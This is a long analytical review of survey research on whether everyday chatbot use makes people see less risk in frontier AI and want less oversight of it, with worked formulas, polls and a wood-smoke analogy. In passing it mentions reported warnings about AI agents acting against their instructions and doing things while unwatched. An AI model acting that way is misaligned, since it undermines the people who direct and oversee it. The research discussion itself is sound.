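| 60% use AI, use lowers worry by 5, and news raises everyone's worry by 3 | 28 | 83 | 50 |

In the first two rows, users are 50 points less worried than non-users, even though using AI has no effect on anyone's worry. Worry also rises by 20 points in both groups, although nobody changes their mind. It rises because the people who start using AI are more worried than existing users but less worried than the remaining non-users. A pollster who tracked only users could wrongly conclude that using AI makes people more worried about it.

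In the last two rows, using AI does calm people, but overall worry still rises by one point. If use lowers worry by d points, the share of users grows by s, and news raises everyone's worry by n points, the average changes by

n − d × s

Here the result is 3 − 5 × 0.4 = 1. Only new users feel the calming effect, but the news reaches everyone, so a fairly small amount of bad news can cancel that effect.

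Real people also use AI because of their job or age, or avoid it because it costs money, so the real gap will be smaller than 50 points. But as long as worry has some influence on who uses AI, part of the gap between users and non-users will exist because less worried people are more likely to use it. Comparing the two groups' averages can't separate that part from the effect of use.

Following the same people over time would help researchers see whether worry drops after someone starts using AI. But people may start using AI because their worry was already falling. Kahan's team also avoided asking the same people twice because respondents may shift their answers to seem open-minded. Researchers could avoid both problems by giving a random group access to AI and comparing them with a group that did not get it.

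### At ease with one's own use

People may also feel comfortable with their own use of AI while worrying about everyone else's. In *I see a double-edged sword*, a national survey of 1,004 Americans, people tended to believe ChatGPT would benefit them more than it would others. They also thought they could use it more critically, ethically and efficiently than other people. The size of this second gap depended on how much people felt they knew about ChatGPT, not on how much they actually knew.

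Somebody with these beliefs could use a chatbot every day, find it harmless and feel reassured about their own risk, but still worry about students, scammers and gullible relatives. Brauner and colleagues cite a related finding by Yigitcanlar and others, that people trust AI more in their personal lives than in the hands of companies and governments. In Brauner and colleagues' own German survey, however, ratings of personal and social risk were almost identical, which is a reason for caution about this distinction. That survey asked about scenarios ten years away, though, so people had no experience of their own to draw on.

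Some people may use AI without feeling at ease. In *Risk Denial in the Age of AI*, Meier, Fragnière and Dubosson (2026) interviewed 13 people from finance, technology, public administration and civil society to explore how people play down AI's risks. A common theme was resigned acceptance, with participants often feeling powerless and seeing the rise of AI as inevitable. The study can't show how common this attitude is, because it used a small convenience sample and showed participants only alarming scenarios.

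The argument about familiarity leaves out employees whose companies require them to work with AI. Their exposure is involuntary, and they have little control over how AI develops. Both are part of the dread factor, so years of daily use could make AI familiar to them without making it seem any safer.

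## Whether feelings about everyday AI carry over to frontier systems

The fourth step of the argument assumes that people who feel at ease with an everyday chatbot feel the same way about frontier systems, the most capable AI of the day. They might, because companies sell their most capable public models as ordinary chatbots. Somebody who asks Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to shorten an email may be using a frontier system without knowing it.

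People easily feel differently about X-rays and nuclear power, since a clinic doesn't look like a reactor. But a friendly AI helper and a powerful AI system can have the same text box.

### One model, two descriptions

Suppose a researcher truthfully describes the same AI model to two people. Anna hears that it drafts letters, and Ben hears that it works unattended for days and finds flaws in software. When asked how risky it is, Anna probably thinks of a wrong date or a clumsy sentence, while Ben probably thinks of criminals exploiting the flaws and of what else the model might do while nobody is watching. Lack of control and large numbers of victims are both part of the dread factor, so Ben should find the model far more dreadful than Anna does.

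Now the researcher reveals that Anna and Ben heard about the same model. Anna may decide that her letter-writer is more dangerous than she thought, or Ben may decide that his system is only a chatbot. The argument about weak demand for oversight holds only if most people reason like Ben. There is slight reason to expect Anna to change her view more than Ben, because in the replication by Efendić's team, texts about high risk changed people's ratings of benefit more than texts about high benefit changed their ratings of risk.

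Most people never hear the two descriptions side by side. *We're living in an AI twilight zone* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) contrasts a typical manager, who uses AI as a search engine and to write better emails and doesn't understand the hype, with an Anthropic employee who watches the models improve all day and is sometimes frightened by them. This is a journalists' sketch, not survey data, but it closely matches the thought experiment. VandeHei and Allen also point out that the large AI companies work with unreleased models weeks before the public sees them, so customers have no experience of those models.

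When a pollster asks about "AI", each person has to decide which AI to think of. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), a review of survey research mainly from North America and Europe, calls AI a varied and shifting concept and warns that results depend heavily on how researchers frame the question. People's hopes and fears suggest that they have several kinds of AI in mind at once. When Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans, 48% put curing diseases such as cancer among their top three hopes for AI, which they cannot have seen a chatbot do. The two most common fears were losing jobs (64%) and becoming mentally dependent on AI (56%), and both could come from tools people already use.

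#### What a label does

Ben and Anna heard long descriptions, but a single word may be enough to change how people see a system. Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2021), in *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, tested ten terms that researchers had used for systems that make or support decisions, including "algorithm", "computer program", "robot" and "artificial intelligence". In their first study, each of 397 people saw one term without further explanation. They rated the system on properties such as how complex, controllable, familiar and human-like it was, and on how well it would do 13 tasks compared with a person. In the second study, 622 people read a short story in which a system assigned maintenance work to a factory employee or judged a call-centre worker from recorded calls. Only the name of the system varied, except in one version where a human manager made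 the decision.

Changing only the term for the system changed how much people trusted it and how complex they thought it was. This is good evidence that labels matter, at least for people who know little else about a system, though the participants were mostly British volunteers on a paid research site.

However, the team also found that people who liked technology more in general saw the systems as more familiar, controllable and competent. This pattern was consistent across the properties the team measured. People's general attitude to technology therefore seems to affect how they see such systems, whatever the researchers call them.

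Langer's team took its terms from earlier research, so it did not test the two labels that matter most for frontier systems, "artificial general intelligence" (AI that can match people at most intellectual work) and "superintelligence" (AI that far surpasses them). If "AI" and "computer program" already produce different ratings, "superintelligence" would probably produce a bigger difference, but that is a guess.

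Changing a question's wording can also distort a trend. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, notes that in 2021 the Pew Research Center, a polling organisation, asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs" and gave recognising speech and pictures as examples. The newer question just says "artificial intelligence (AI)". In 2021, people who were more concerned than excited outnumbered those who were more excited than concerned by about two to one. In 2026, the ratio was more than five to one. Most of this large change is surely real, but some of it may come from the new wording, because the older question pointed people towards modest, familiar software and the newer one lets them imagine any kind of AI.

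### One general feeling, or separate pictures

People may have one general feeling about everything called AI, in which case liking a chatbot makes all of it seem less risky, including frontier systems. Or they may think of frontier systems separately and dread them however pleasant they find their own chatbot.

These are extremes, and a simple formula covers the ground between them. Say that a person rates the risk of the chatbot and of frontier systems from 0 to 100, and that

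frontier risk = a + b × chatbot risk

Here b is the carry-over, or how many points the frontier rating moves when the chatbot rating moves by one, and a is the risk people would see in frontier systems even if they thought the chatbot perfectly safe. The table uses invented numbers to show what happens when a person gets used to a chatbot and lowers its risk rating from 40 to 20.

| | a | b | Frontier risk before | Frontier risk after |
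| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One general feeling | 0 | 1 | 40 | 20 |
| Separate pictures | 70 | 0 | 70 | 70 |
| A mixture | 50 | 0.5 | 70 | 60 |

In the mixed case, feelings do carry over, so people who like their chatbot see less risk in frontier systems than people who don't, but both groups still see a lot. The argument about weak demand for oversight requires both strong carry-over (large b) and low baseline perceived risk (small a).

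Correlations between people's attitudes bear on b, while polls that find widespread alarm bear mostly on a, so a strong result of one kind doesn't refute a strong result of the other.

### Worries that rise and fall together

The best-known evidence that people have one general feeling about AI is that those who worry about one thing it might do tend to worry about the others. For *What concerns people about AI?*, a study for the website Clearer Thinking, Travis M. had 403 Americans rate 16 concerns in October 2025, on a scale from 0 ("not at all concerned") to 4 ("extremely concerned"). The concerns ranged from low-quality AI content and job losses to autonomous weapons and superintelligence. All of them correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.48, and in a factor analysis, a single dominant factor accounted for about 50% of the variation.

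Those two figures are nearly the same fact. If every pair of the 16 ratings correlated at exactly 0.48, the main factor would account for

(1 + 15 × 0.48) / 16 = 0.51

or 51% of the variation. So the dominant factor is a summary of moderately strong correlations, and half of the variation still lies outside it. For a typical pair of concerns, a correlation of 0.48 means that one accounts for about 23% of the differences in the other (0.48 squared). Knowing how much somebody worries about job losses therefore helps to predict how much they worry about superintelligence, but it leaves plenty of room for a separate opinion.

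Some of the correlation may also have little to do with AI. People differ in how readily they tick "extremely concerned", and someone who does so for every item will look like a person with one strong feeling. A list that included a few unrelated dangers, such as house fires or mad cow disease, would show how much of the factor is a habit of answering or a general tendency to worry. (Kahan's team used that kind of comparison for nanotechnology.)

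The more serious limitation is that all 16 items described harms. Participants did not rate how much they liked or used a chatbot, so the single factor shows that people who worry more about one AI harm tend to worry more about the others, but not that pleasant experience lowers those worries.

#### From civilian to military AI

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) comes closer to testing step four, because it examines whether people's general view of AI extends to a kind of AI that hardly any of them have encountered. It analyses survey answers from 9,000 people, 1,000 each in the United States, China, Taiwan and six European countries. Participants said how appropriate they found six military uses of AI, from analysing satellite images to a defence system that finds and destroys enemy units without human intervention.

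The researchers tested whether people judge military AI by their view of AI in general, by a moral objection to machines that kill, or by their attitude to military force. Seeing AI as beneficial to society predicted support best, ahead of a hawkish view of foreign policy. The moral objection mattered mainly for the fully autonomous weapon. A single scale fit the answers to all six questions almost as well as separate scales for lethal and non-lethal uses.

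That looks like fairly large-scale carry-over, and Jungherr and his colleagues suggest that everyday experience with AI shapes people's views more than military considerations do. But their questions about benefits covered economic growth, government planning, political parties' communication with voters and threats to humanity, not whether people enjoyed using a translator or a chatbot. The survey shows that a broad belief in AI's promise extends to unfamiliar uses, but it doesn't show where that belief comes from.

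Also contrary to the researchers' expectations, people who saw more risk in AI were somewhat more supportive of military AI, perhaps because they thought their country could not do without it. The Chinese survey behind the idea of "vigilant trust" found a similar positive link between perceived risk and acceptance. Support for a use of AI is therefore a poor measure of how risky people think it is.

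Fully autonomous weapons were the least supported use in every country, and the one where a specific objection came into play. The Germans in Brauner's survey were similarly uneasy about AI that makes decisions about people. People seem to fall back on their general view of AI until a system is described as acting alone on something grave. A frontier system that works unattended for days would fit that description better than a chatbot would, although writing code is less grave than killing.

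### Extinction and superintelligence

The evidence that people view everyday AI and future systems separately comes mainly from polls about catastrophe. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University, September 2026) reported that 38% of Americans were very concerned, and 35% somewhat concerned, that future AI systems could threaten human survival, while 25% were not so concerned or not concerned at all. The combined 73% would be surprising if most people's feelings about AI came from harmless chatbots and carried over to future systems.

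The 73% figure is less dramatic than it sounds. Quinnipiac asked whether future systems "could potentially" threaten survival, and people may be somewhat concerned about a possibility they think is very remote. Roser reasonably takes the figure to mean that most Americans believe there is such a risk, but Quinnipiac didn't ask how likely they thought it was. The poll also came soon after widely reported warnings about AI agents that act against their instructions.

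Other polling from that month points the same way. Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) described a Politico poll in which most Americans thought AI could destroy humanity. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), which probably covers the same poll, says about two-thirds of respondents saw a moderate risk. The headline writer chose the word "terrified", but people can see a moderate risk and still think about it calmly, and the old dread scale measured calmness.

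#### The same people, asked about daily life

Quinnipiac also asked whether AI would do more good or more harm in people's day-to-day lives; 53% said more harm and 34% said more good. The argument is about the second group, who expect AI to be good for them personally, and the question is whether they also worry about human survival.

The published totals don't show exactly how many people hold both views, but they do set a minimum. The 34% who expect AI to improve their daily lives and the 73% who are concerned that it could threaten humanity add up to 107%, so the two groups must overlap by at least 7 percentage points. That means at least a fifth of the first group (7 out of 34) is also in the second.

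That is the smallest possible overlap, and it would occur only if everyone who was unconcerned about survival also expected AI to be good for daily life. If the two opinions were unrelated, 73% of the optimists would be concerned, the same share as among all respondents. The true figure would be nearer a fifth if people had one general feeling about AI, and nearer three-quarters if they pictured everyday AI and frontier systems separately. Quinnipiac has the individual answers and could settle this by publishing a table that breaks down one question by the other.

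#### Asking people to compare

Advanced AI looks less frightening when people compare it with other dangers. In the Clearer Thinking study, superintelligence ranked 13th of 16 concerns, while misinformation, scams and authoritarian control came top. On average, people were still more than "somewhat concerned" about superintelligence, but they gave higher ratings to things that criminals and governments can do with existing tools. In the Quinnipiac poll, 52% worried more about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about AI agents doing harm on their own.

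This result fits neither possibility neatly. If people felt a special dread of advanced AI, we would expect it near the top of the list. Most of the items had similar averages, as we would expect if people had one feeling about all AI.

As in the German survey, the order may also reflect how real each danger seems more than how terrible it would be, since most people have seen a scam. The participants answered in October 2025, almost a year before the Quinnipiac poll and the warnings that preceded it, so opinions about superintelligence may have hardened since.

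A small experiment within the Clearer Thinking study suggests that the amount of detail people read didn't affect their concern much. Half of the participants read one sentence about each concern, and the other half also read a longer account, which for superintelligence mentioned a billion coordinated AIs and the possible end of life on Earth. Averaged over all 16 concerns, the people who read more were only 0.14 points more concerned on a scale from 0 to 4, a difference that chance could easily explain. Most participants said they knew at least a moderate amount about AI, so they may have already formed their views. Both versions used the words "AI" and "superintelligence", so the experiment didn't test the effect of those labels.

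### What people expect for themselves and for everyone else

People may like what AI does for them and still worry about its effects on society. The Clearer Thinking participants rated their concern about AI's effects on their own lives and on society. For their own lives, 35% reported high concern and 36% low concern, compared with 55% and 21% for society. While 54% gave the same answer to both questions, 43% worried more about society and only 2.4% worried more about themselves.

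This result is very lopsided, unlike that of Brauner's German survey, in which ratings of personal and social risk were almost interchangeable. The difference is probably because the Germans rated single future scenarios, while the Americans gave an overall verdict, which leaves more room for thinking "I'll be fine".

The result weakens one way that comfort with AI might spread, the inference from "it has done me no harm" to "it will do no harm". But it doesn't show that people feel differently about chatbots and frontier systems, since someone can worry about society because of deepfakes made with ordinary software.

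Interviews with enthusiastic users give the same impression. For *What 81,000 people want from AI*, an AI interviewed people from 159 countries about their hopes and fears, and Anthropic concluded that hope and alarm mostly occurred in the same people rather than dividing them into camps. One Israeli lawyer, for example, uses AI to review contracts but fears losing the ability to read without its help. The participants were all Claude users who chose to be interviewed, so they don't represent the public, but they are the people who should feel reassured if the argument is right.

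#### How far people think AI will go

Whether feelings carry over may depend on how different people expect frontier systems to be from the chatbot they know. If next year's AI is a slightly better letter-writer, there is no reason to feel differently about it. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, put largely the same questions to 10,980 American adults and 1,334 members of Anthropic's staff in August 2026. The two groups had similar views of what AI can already do. They differed greatly about the future:

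| | US public | Anthropic staff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| AI will be able to do at least 80% of my current work by 2030 | 5% | over half |
| Average share of own working time that AI could cover by 2030 | 28% | 75% |
| A task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI (among those who use it at work) | 26% | 59% |

The rows about work cover only people with jobs. The public sample came from an online panel that anyone can join, the staff survey was an internal poll, and the researchers left out the 12% to 21% of the public who answered "don't know" to a given question. The gaps are so wide that these limitations are unlikely to matter much. When the pollsters surveyed the public again in September, the share expecting a Nobel-level discovery had risen to 44%.

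Most Americans expect AI to take over a modest part of their own work, and they may well see frontier systems as a better version of the AI they already have. That suggests people have one general feeling about AI, which covers both everyday and frontier systems. Yet about two in five also expect AI to rival the best scientists within a few years, far more than expect it to do most of their own job. Some of them probably do work that software can't easily do, such as plumbing. Others may think of the AI they use and the AI in the news as different things.

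In this survey, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong among the public and the staff. This runs against the idea that usefulness reassures people, because their impressions of AI in their own work carried over to society at large as a warning. Someone who finds AI very capable has reason to think it can do more harm as well as more good.

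The views of the people who know frontier systems best don't predict how everyone else will feel about them. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds AI experts far more positive than the American public about AI's effect on jobs (73% against 23%), the economy (69% against 21%) and medical care (84% against 44%). Yet VandeHei and Allen report that Anthropic's head of alignment science, who works on making AI systems do what people intend, puts the odds that AI will kill humanity within a decade at more than 10%. Such people use the best models for hours a day, and some of them both like and dread the models. Some also chose their jobs because they were already worried.

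The public's fears about advanced AI, by contrast, seem to differ in kind from the faults people see in chatbots. In Wiblin's 2025 interview with Eileen Yam, who directs research on science and society at Pew, the findings that stand out are fears that AI will degrade basic human abilities and that nobody can really control it. People who use a chatbot successfully learn something about the first fear but almost nothing about the second.

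### What a study would have to measure

To find out whether people have one general feeling about AI or separate pictures of everyday and frontier systems, researchers would first have to ask the same people, on the same scales, about the AI product they use most and a frontier system described in the questionnaire. That would give estimates of both a and b. Existing surveys rarely do this. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), for instance, breaks down each answer by how much people use AI, which is useful, but calmer people may be more likely to use AI in the first place.

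So the researchers would also need to vary something at random. They could do this in three ways, each of which should give different results depending on which of the two possibilities is true.

| What the researchers change | If people have one general feeling | If people keep separate pictures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Half the sample gets a good chatbot for several months | Chatbots and frontier systems both come to seem safer | Only chatbots come to seem safer |
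| People read about the same model as a letter-writer or as a system that works unattended | The two descriptions get similar risk ratings | The unattended system gets much higher ratings |
| Half the sample reads about a danger specific to frontier systems | Their own chatbot also comes to seem riskier | Their view of their own chatbot stays the same |

The chatbot experiment bears most directly on the argument because it tests whether reassurance spreads from the everyday product to the frontier. The other two are cheaper to run. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI? (2026)* offers a workable template. Participants answer questions about AI before and after reading one of five packets of articles. Four packets each pair one of two types of AI system with either human-like or plain language. The fifth contains alarming articles about large-scale risks, to check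 that a single reading session can shift opinions at all. Without such a check, a null result might only mean that the texts were too weak.

The questions would have to cover feelings as well as opinions. Dreksler and colleagues looked at a database of about 1,800 survey questions on AI and found that the vast majority concern what people think rather than what they feel or do. A person who believes that advanced AI is dangerous but feels little about it may answer like someone who dreads it, yet behave quite differently. The dread scales of the psychometric paradigm would help, particularly those for control and catastrophe, as would an open question about what came to mind when people read "AI".

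Size is a practical obstacle. Suppose several months with a chatbot lower its perceived risk by 5 points out of 100, and half of that carries over, so the frontier rating falls by 2.5. If people's ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, then detecting the difference between two groups with the usual 80% probability takes

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 25² / 2.5² ≈ 1,570

people in each group, or more than 3,000 altogether. Asking everyone before and after would reduce that number. An experiment with a few hundred people would probably find no carry-over even if half of the feeling did carry over.

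Finally, the average carry-over may describe hardly anyone. It would be 0.5 if half the population had one feeling about all AI and the other half had separate feelings about everyday and frontier systems. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* makes a similar point about the usual analysis of such surveys, which estimates average effects and so can't detect groups that organise their concerns differently. In the experiments, researchers could look for such groups by having each person rate several everyday products and several frontier systems, enough to estimate each person's carry-over.

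## How perceived risk shapes the demand for oversight

The last step of the argument is that demand for oversight follows perceived risk, so people who feel at ease with AI won't press anyone to oversee it. American polls seem to contradict this, because most people say that AI is moving too fast and that the government has done too little to regulate it. But people can tell a pollster that AI needs rules without caring very much about the issue.

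### Five measures of demand

Researchers can measure demand for oversight in at least five ways:

- *Support in principle* is agreement that AI needs regulation.
- *Strength of feeling* is how firmly people hold that view.
- *Salience* is how high AI ranks among all the issues they care about.
- *Willingness to accept a cost* is whether they would still want oversight if it meant slower progress, or dearer or weaker products.
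- *Support for particular rules* is agreement with a specific measure, such as independent testing.

The difference between having an opinion on AI regulation and voting on it matters to politicians. In the summer of 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 68% of Americans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, and 8% thought it had done too much. If 100 voters were divided this way, and two of the 68 and four of the eight would change their vote over the issue, a candidate would gain a net two votes by opposing regulation, even though its supporters outnumber its opponents by more than eight to one.

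Countries can also rank differently on different measures of demand for oversight. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026, *Governing Artificial Intelligence*) surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025. Chinese respondents agreed most strongly that AI requires regulation. But when people had to choose between rules meant to make AI safer and rules meant to promote innovation, China and India were the two countries where the preference for safety fell just short of statistical significance.

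### Dread and strict regulation

The claim that demand for oversight follows perceived risk comes from psychometric studies, and its best-known statement is in Paul Slovic's *Perception of risk* (1987). In those studies, the higher a hazard scored on the dread factor, the riskier people thought it was, the more they wanted its risk reduced, and the more strictly they wanted it regulated by law.

This result comes from comparing averages across hazards, so it does not show whether, among people judging the same technology, those who dread it less also want laxer rules. Even the comparison between hazards may be less reliable, since Fox-Glassman and Weber found only a weak relation between how risky an item seemed and how much safer people wanted it to be.

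### The case of wood smoke

Wood heaters are a useful test of the argument at the level of individuals because people like them, use them every day and often live with the smoke. In *Keeping the home fires burning*, Hine, Marks and colleagues surveyed 256 residents of a small Australian city with heavy winter smoke. Wood-heater users felt more positive about the heaters than non-users did, saw fewer health risks in the smoke and gave less support to policies for controlling it. If the argument holds for AI, its users should differ from non-users in the same way.

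The same survey suggests that liking something can weaken demand for oversight in another way. Perceived risk predicted support for controls less well among people who had positive feelings about wood heating. Someone who enjoys a wood fire may therefore know that the smoke is harmful and still not want a rule against it.

A later survey of 265 residents of Armidale, Australia, measured support for three kinds of policy on wood heating. People with more positive feelings about wood heating gave less support to regulation, such as restrictions on burning and stricter standards for heaters. This link was explained entirely by the benefits and drawbacks they expected from wood heating. Feelings had no relation to support for financial incentives or public education, which people of all kinds endorsed. The researchers found no group of residents who both loved their fires and worried about the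 smoke.

Kettle, Carsten Conner and colleagues (2024) studied the same three kinds of policy around Fairbanks, Alaska, in *Examining public preferences for wood smoke mitigation policies in the sub-Arctic*. They posted questionnaires to 3,000 people and got 442 back, so people with strong views may be overrepresented. Feelings and perceived health risks again helped predict support for regulation, as did trust in local government. People who thought the pollution measurements and risk estimates were uncertain supported regulation less.

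In 2018, residents of the area narrowly passed a measure that took away the local government's power to regulate home heating and enforce bans on burning. The vote shows that a community can vote against oversight of a known danger when the rules would apply to its own homes. Heating costs and a dislike of interference also played a part, so it doesn't prove that fondness for wood stoves decided the result.

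The main reason to be careful about applying the result to AI is that the rules apply to different people. A ban on burning restricts stove owners, whereas rules on testing AI models apply to a few large companies, and a chatbot's user might not notice them. Feeling comfortable with a technology should reduce support for oversight less when somebody else has to comply.

### Three predictions

The evidence so far allows three predictions about AI.

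If comfort lowers demand, people who use AI and people who see large benefits in it should support oversight less than others do.

If people demand oversight because they dread a technology, their support for overseeing frontier systems should not depend on whether they use AI, since using a pleasant chatbot won't make them dread those systems any less.

The third possibility is that nearly everyone supports oversight, in which case perceived risk can affect only how strongly people want it and how much they care about it compared with other issues. A survey question that nearly everyone answers the same way is almost useless for testing whether perceived risk matters. Suppose that 97% of people agree that AI needs rules, and that half of the population sees a high risk in it. Even if everyone who disagrees sees a low risk, support will be 100% in one half and 94% in the other, so the gap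 can't exceed six points, and the correlation between seeing a high risk and supporting rules can't exceed 0.18. If 68% support a measure, the gap could be as large as 64 points.

### What Americans say about pace and regulation

The AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, interviewed 2,140 American adults in late September 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI technology in the United States was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 27% answered "about right".

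Other pollsters get similar figures. YouGov (2026) found 71% saying "too fast" and 2% "too slowly" in early May. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) put the figures at 63% and 2% in February. Pew also recorded 16% as "not sure", which AP-NORC did not report. The share saying "too fast" is almost the same in the Pew and AP-NORC polls, while the other answers are much less common in Pew's. Although these two polls were seven months apart, this hints that people who say AI is moving too fast are not just guessing because they have to pick an answer.

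The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked people whether the government had done "too little", "too much" or "about the right amount" to regulate AI. In June and July 2026, 68% chose "too little", up from 65% in February and March, a change small enough to be chance. People did not become more enthusiastic about AI. Pew Research Center (2026) asks how "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes people feel. In June, 52% were more concerned than excited and 9% more excited than concerned, compared with 50% and 10% a year earlier.

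Answers to these questions differ by party. AP-NORC found that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said AI was moving "too fast". In a YouGov poll at the end of May, the figures were 71% and 66%. The gap may have grown since then because President Trump has resisted calls to slow AI down, though the difference could also come from comparing two pollsters. Annenberg found that 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. Some of the Democrats were probably judging the Trump administration as much as the danger of AI, since the question was about what the government had done.

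Democrats most want the government to do more to regulate AI, but they also doubt that more regulation would work. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that they now have less confidence than Republicans in the US government's ability to regulate AI effectively.

#### Seven countries

Support in principle isn't an American peculiarity. Lundgren and Tallberg asked people "to what extent do you agree or disagree that AI requires regulation", with answers from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree):

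| Country | Average agreement | Standard deviation | Preference for safety over innovation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| China | 5.59 | 1.00 | Not significant |
| United Kingdom | 5.54 | 1.47 | Among the strongest |
| United States | 5.40 | 1.59 | Among the strongest |
| Germany | 5.30 | 1.44 | Among the strongest |
| Brazil | 5.28 | 1.66 | Weaker |
| South Africa | 5.07 | 1.89 | Weaker |
| India | 4.77 | 1.97 | Not significant |

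The average across all countries was 5.28, where 4 is neutral and 7 is strong agreement. People in every country lean towards regulation on average, but their support seems mild. The large standard deviations in India and South Africa mean that quite a lot of people there disagree.

Chinese respondents rated every proposal in the survey higher than others did, even though Chinese people were relatively positive about AI in earlier surveys. This does not fit the idea that countries where people see less risk in AI want less regulation, but Lundgren and Tallberg attribute the high ratings to different habits in using rating scales. The first column is therefore a poor basis for ranking countries.

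### Users and non-users

Annenberg's data allow the most direct test of whether comfort lowers demand, because they break down each answer by how often people had used AI in the past month:

| | Never | Up to a few times | Many times or almost daily |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expect AI's impact on the US to be negative | 54% | 40% | 29% |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 71% | 70% | 63% |
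| Government has done too much | 13% | 8% | 6% |
| Oppose new data centres in their area | 64% | 60% | 60% |

Heavy users are 25 points more optimistic than non-users, but the two groups differ by only eight points on regulation, with a margin of error of about nine points. The difference is in the direction the comfort prediction implies, as it was in the earlier wave (67% against 60%), though most of the respondents were the same people in both waves. If the gap is real, it is small compared with the 22-point gap between Democrats and Republicans.

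If every American became a heavy AI user and answered as heavy users do now, the share saying the government has done too little would fall from 68% to 63%. Even that drop assumes that using AI caused the whole gap between heavy users and other Americans, so the spread of AI could do little to weaken this kind of support.

Among heavy users, 63% say the government has done too little to regulate AI, but only 29% expect AI to have a negative impact. So at least 34% of heavy users want more regulation without expecting AI to do harm overall, and they make up more than half of the heavy users who want more regulation. Some may see AI as people see cars, as something worth having that also needs rules. Others may be unsure how it will turn out.

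Age is another test, because younger people use AI more. CBS News (2026) reported that younger Americans were somewhat less likely than older ones to expect AI to reduce jobs, and suggested that familiarity might be the reason. Annenberg, however, found that 69% of people under 30 expected AI to have a negative effect on jobs, compared with 50% of people aged 65 and over. They were also the age group most likely to say that the government had done too little to regulate AI (74%), even though only 15% of them had not used it in the past month, compared with 34% of the oldest group.

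Trends over time don't support the comfort prediction either. Quinnipiac University reported in March 2026 that Americans' use of AI had increased while their views of it had soured. Use could still have a calming effect that bad news outweighs, but wider use hasn't yet reduced demand for oversight.

### How strongly perceived risk predicts support

*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) shows most clearly how strongly perceived risk is linked to demand for oversight. It analysed answers from 1,099 American adults in mid-2023 and measured perceived risk by how far they agreed with four statements. One said that AI is likely to cause human extinction, and the other three said that robots or AIs may harm the respondent, people in the USA and future generations.

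They also averaged people's answers into two measures of demand. One was support for slowing AI down through public campaigns or government regulation. The other was support for banning three things: artificial general intelligence that is smarter than humans, data centres large enough to train such systems, and sentient AI. On scales from 1 to 7, support averaged 4.79 for slowing down and 4.71 for bans, so people leaned slightly towards both.

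The next table shows how each factor predicted support, controlling for the other factors and for age, sex, income, education, ethnicity and politics. The coefficients are standardised. The last column gives each factor's correlation with *exposure* (how often people said they came across AI systems and news about AI).

| | Slowing AI down | Banning advanced AI | Correlation with exposure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
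| Perceived risk | +0.51 | +0.61 | −0.11 |
| Trust in AI technologies | −0.18 | −0.16 | +0.49 |
| Trust in AI companies | −0.10 | +0.06 (not significant) | +0.41 |
| Trust in governments | +0.08 | +0.08 | +0.42 |
| Exposure to AI | −0.03 (not significant) | +0.01 (not significant) | |

Perceived risk is by far the strongest predictor of support for AI oversight. Together with the other factors, it accounts for about 45% of the variance in support, while demographic traits and exposure alone account for 6% to 8%. This is good evidence that people who see more risk in AI want more control over it. Earlier research found the same link when comparing hazards, and this result extends it to differences between individuals.

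The coefficient also implies that perceived risk would have to fall a lot before the average American stopped supporting a slowdown in AI. Support for slowing AI down has a standard deviation of 1.56, so a fall of one standard deviation in perceived risk would be associated with a drop of 0.51 × 1.56 = 0.8 points in support. That would move the average American's support from 4.79 to almost exactly neutral. One standard deviation of perceived risk is 1.6 points on a seven-point scale, which is a very large change in public opinion.

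Exposure to AI has far too small an effect to produce such a change. People with more exposure supported slowing AI less (a correlation of −0.21). A regression can split this correlation into a part for each factor, equal to the factor's coefficient multiplied by its correlation with exposure. Perceived risk contributes 0.51 × −0.11, or about −0.06, and trust in AI technologies contributes −0.18 × 0.49, or about −0.09. Trust in companies adds −0.04, trust in governments takes away 0.03, and the rest comes from exposure itself and demographic traits.

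So perceived risk accounts for only about a quarter of the already weak relationship between familiarity with AI and demand for oversight. People who often come across AI see only slightly less risk in it than others do, but they trust it a good deal more. If familiarity does weaken demand for oversight, it probably does so mainly by increasing trust in the technology and in the companies that make it, neither of which was part of the argument.

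People who trust government more tend to be less supportive of slowing AI (a correlation of −0.28), because they also tend to trust AI and its makers more. But among people who trust AI equally, those who trust government more want more regulation. This makes sense, since people have little reason to ask for oversight from a body they think is incompetent. Low confidence in the US government could therefore weaken demand for oversight even among people who are frightened of AI.

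Bullock's data have several weaknesses. The survey dates from 2023, when far fewer people used chatbots. The exposure measure mixes using AI with reading about it, which may have opposite effects. Every answer came from one questionnaire, so a general dislike of AI could raise both perceived risk and support for bans without either causing the other. The survey also didn't measure perceived benefit, so it can't show whether people who find AI very useful want less oversight.

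#### Opportunity or risk?

Lundgren and Tallberg come a little closer to measuring perceived benefit. Their risk question runs from "always an opportunity" to "always a risk", so a low score means someone sees AI mainly as an opportunity. People with high scores agreed more than people with low scores that AI requires regulation, and they preferred safety to innovation by a much wider margin. This fits the prediction that seeing benefits lowers demand for oversight, though a single scale can't distinguish people who see great benefits from people who see little risk.

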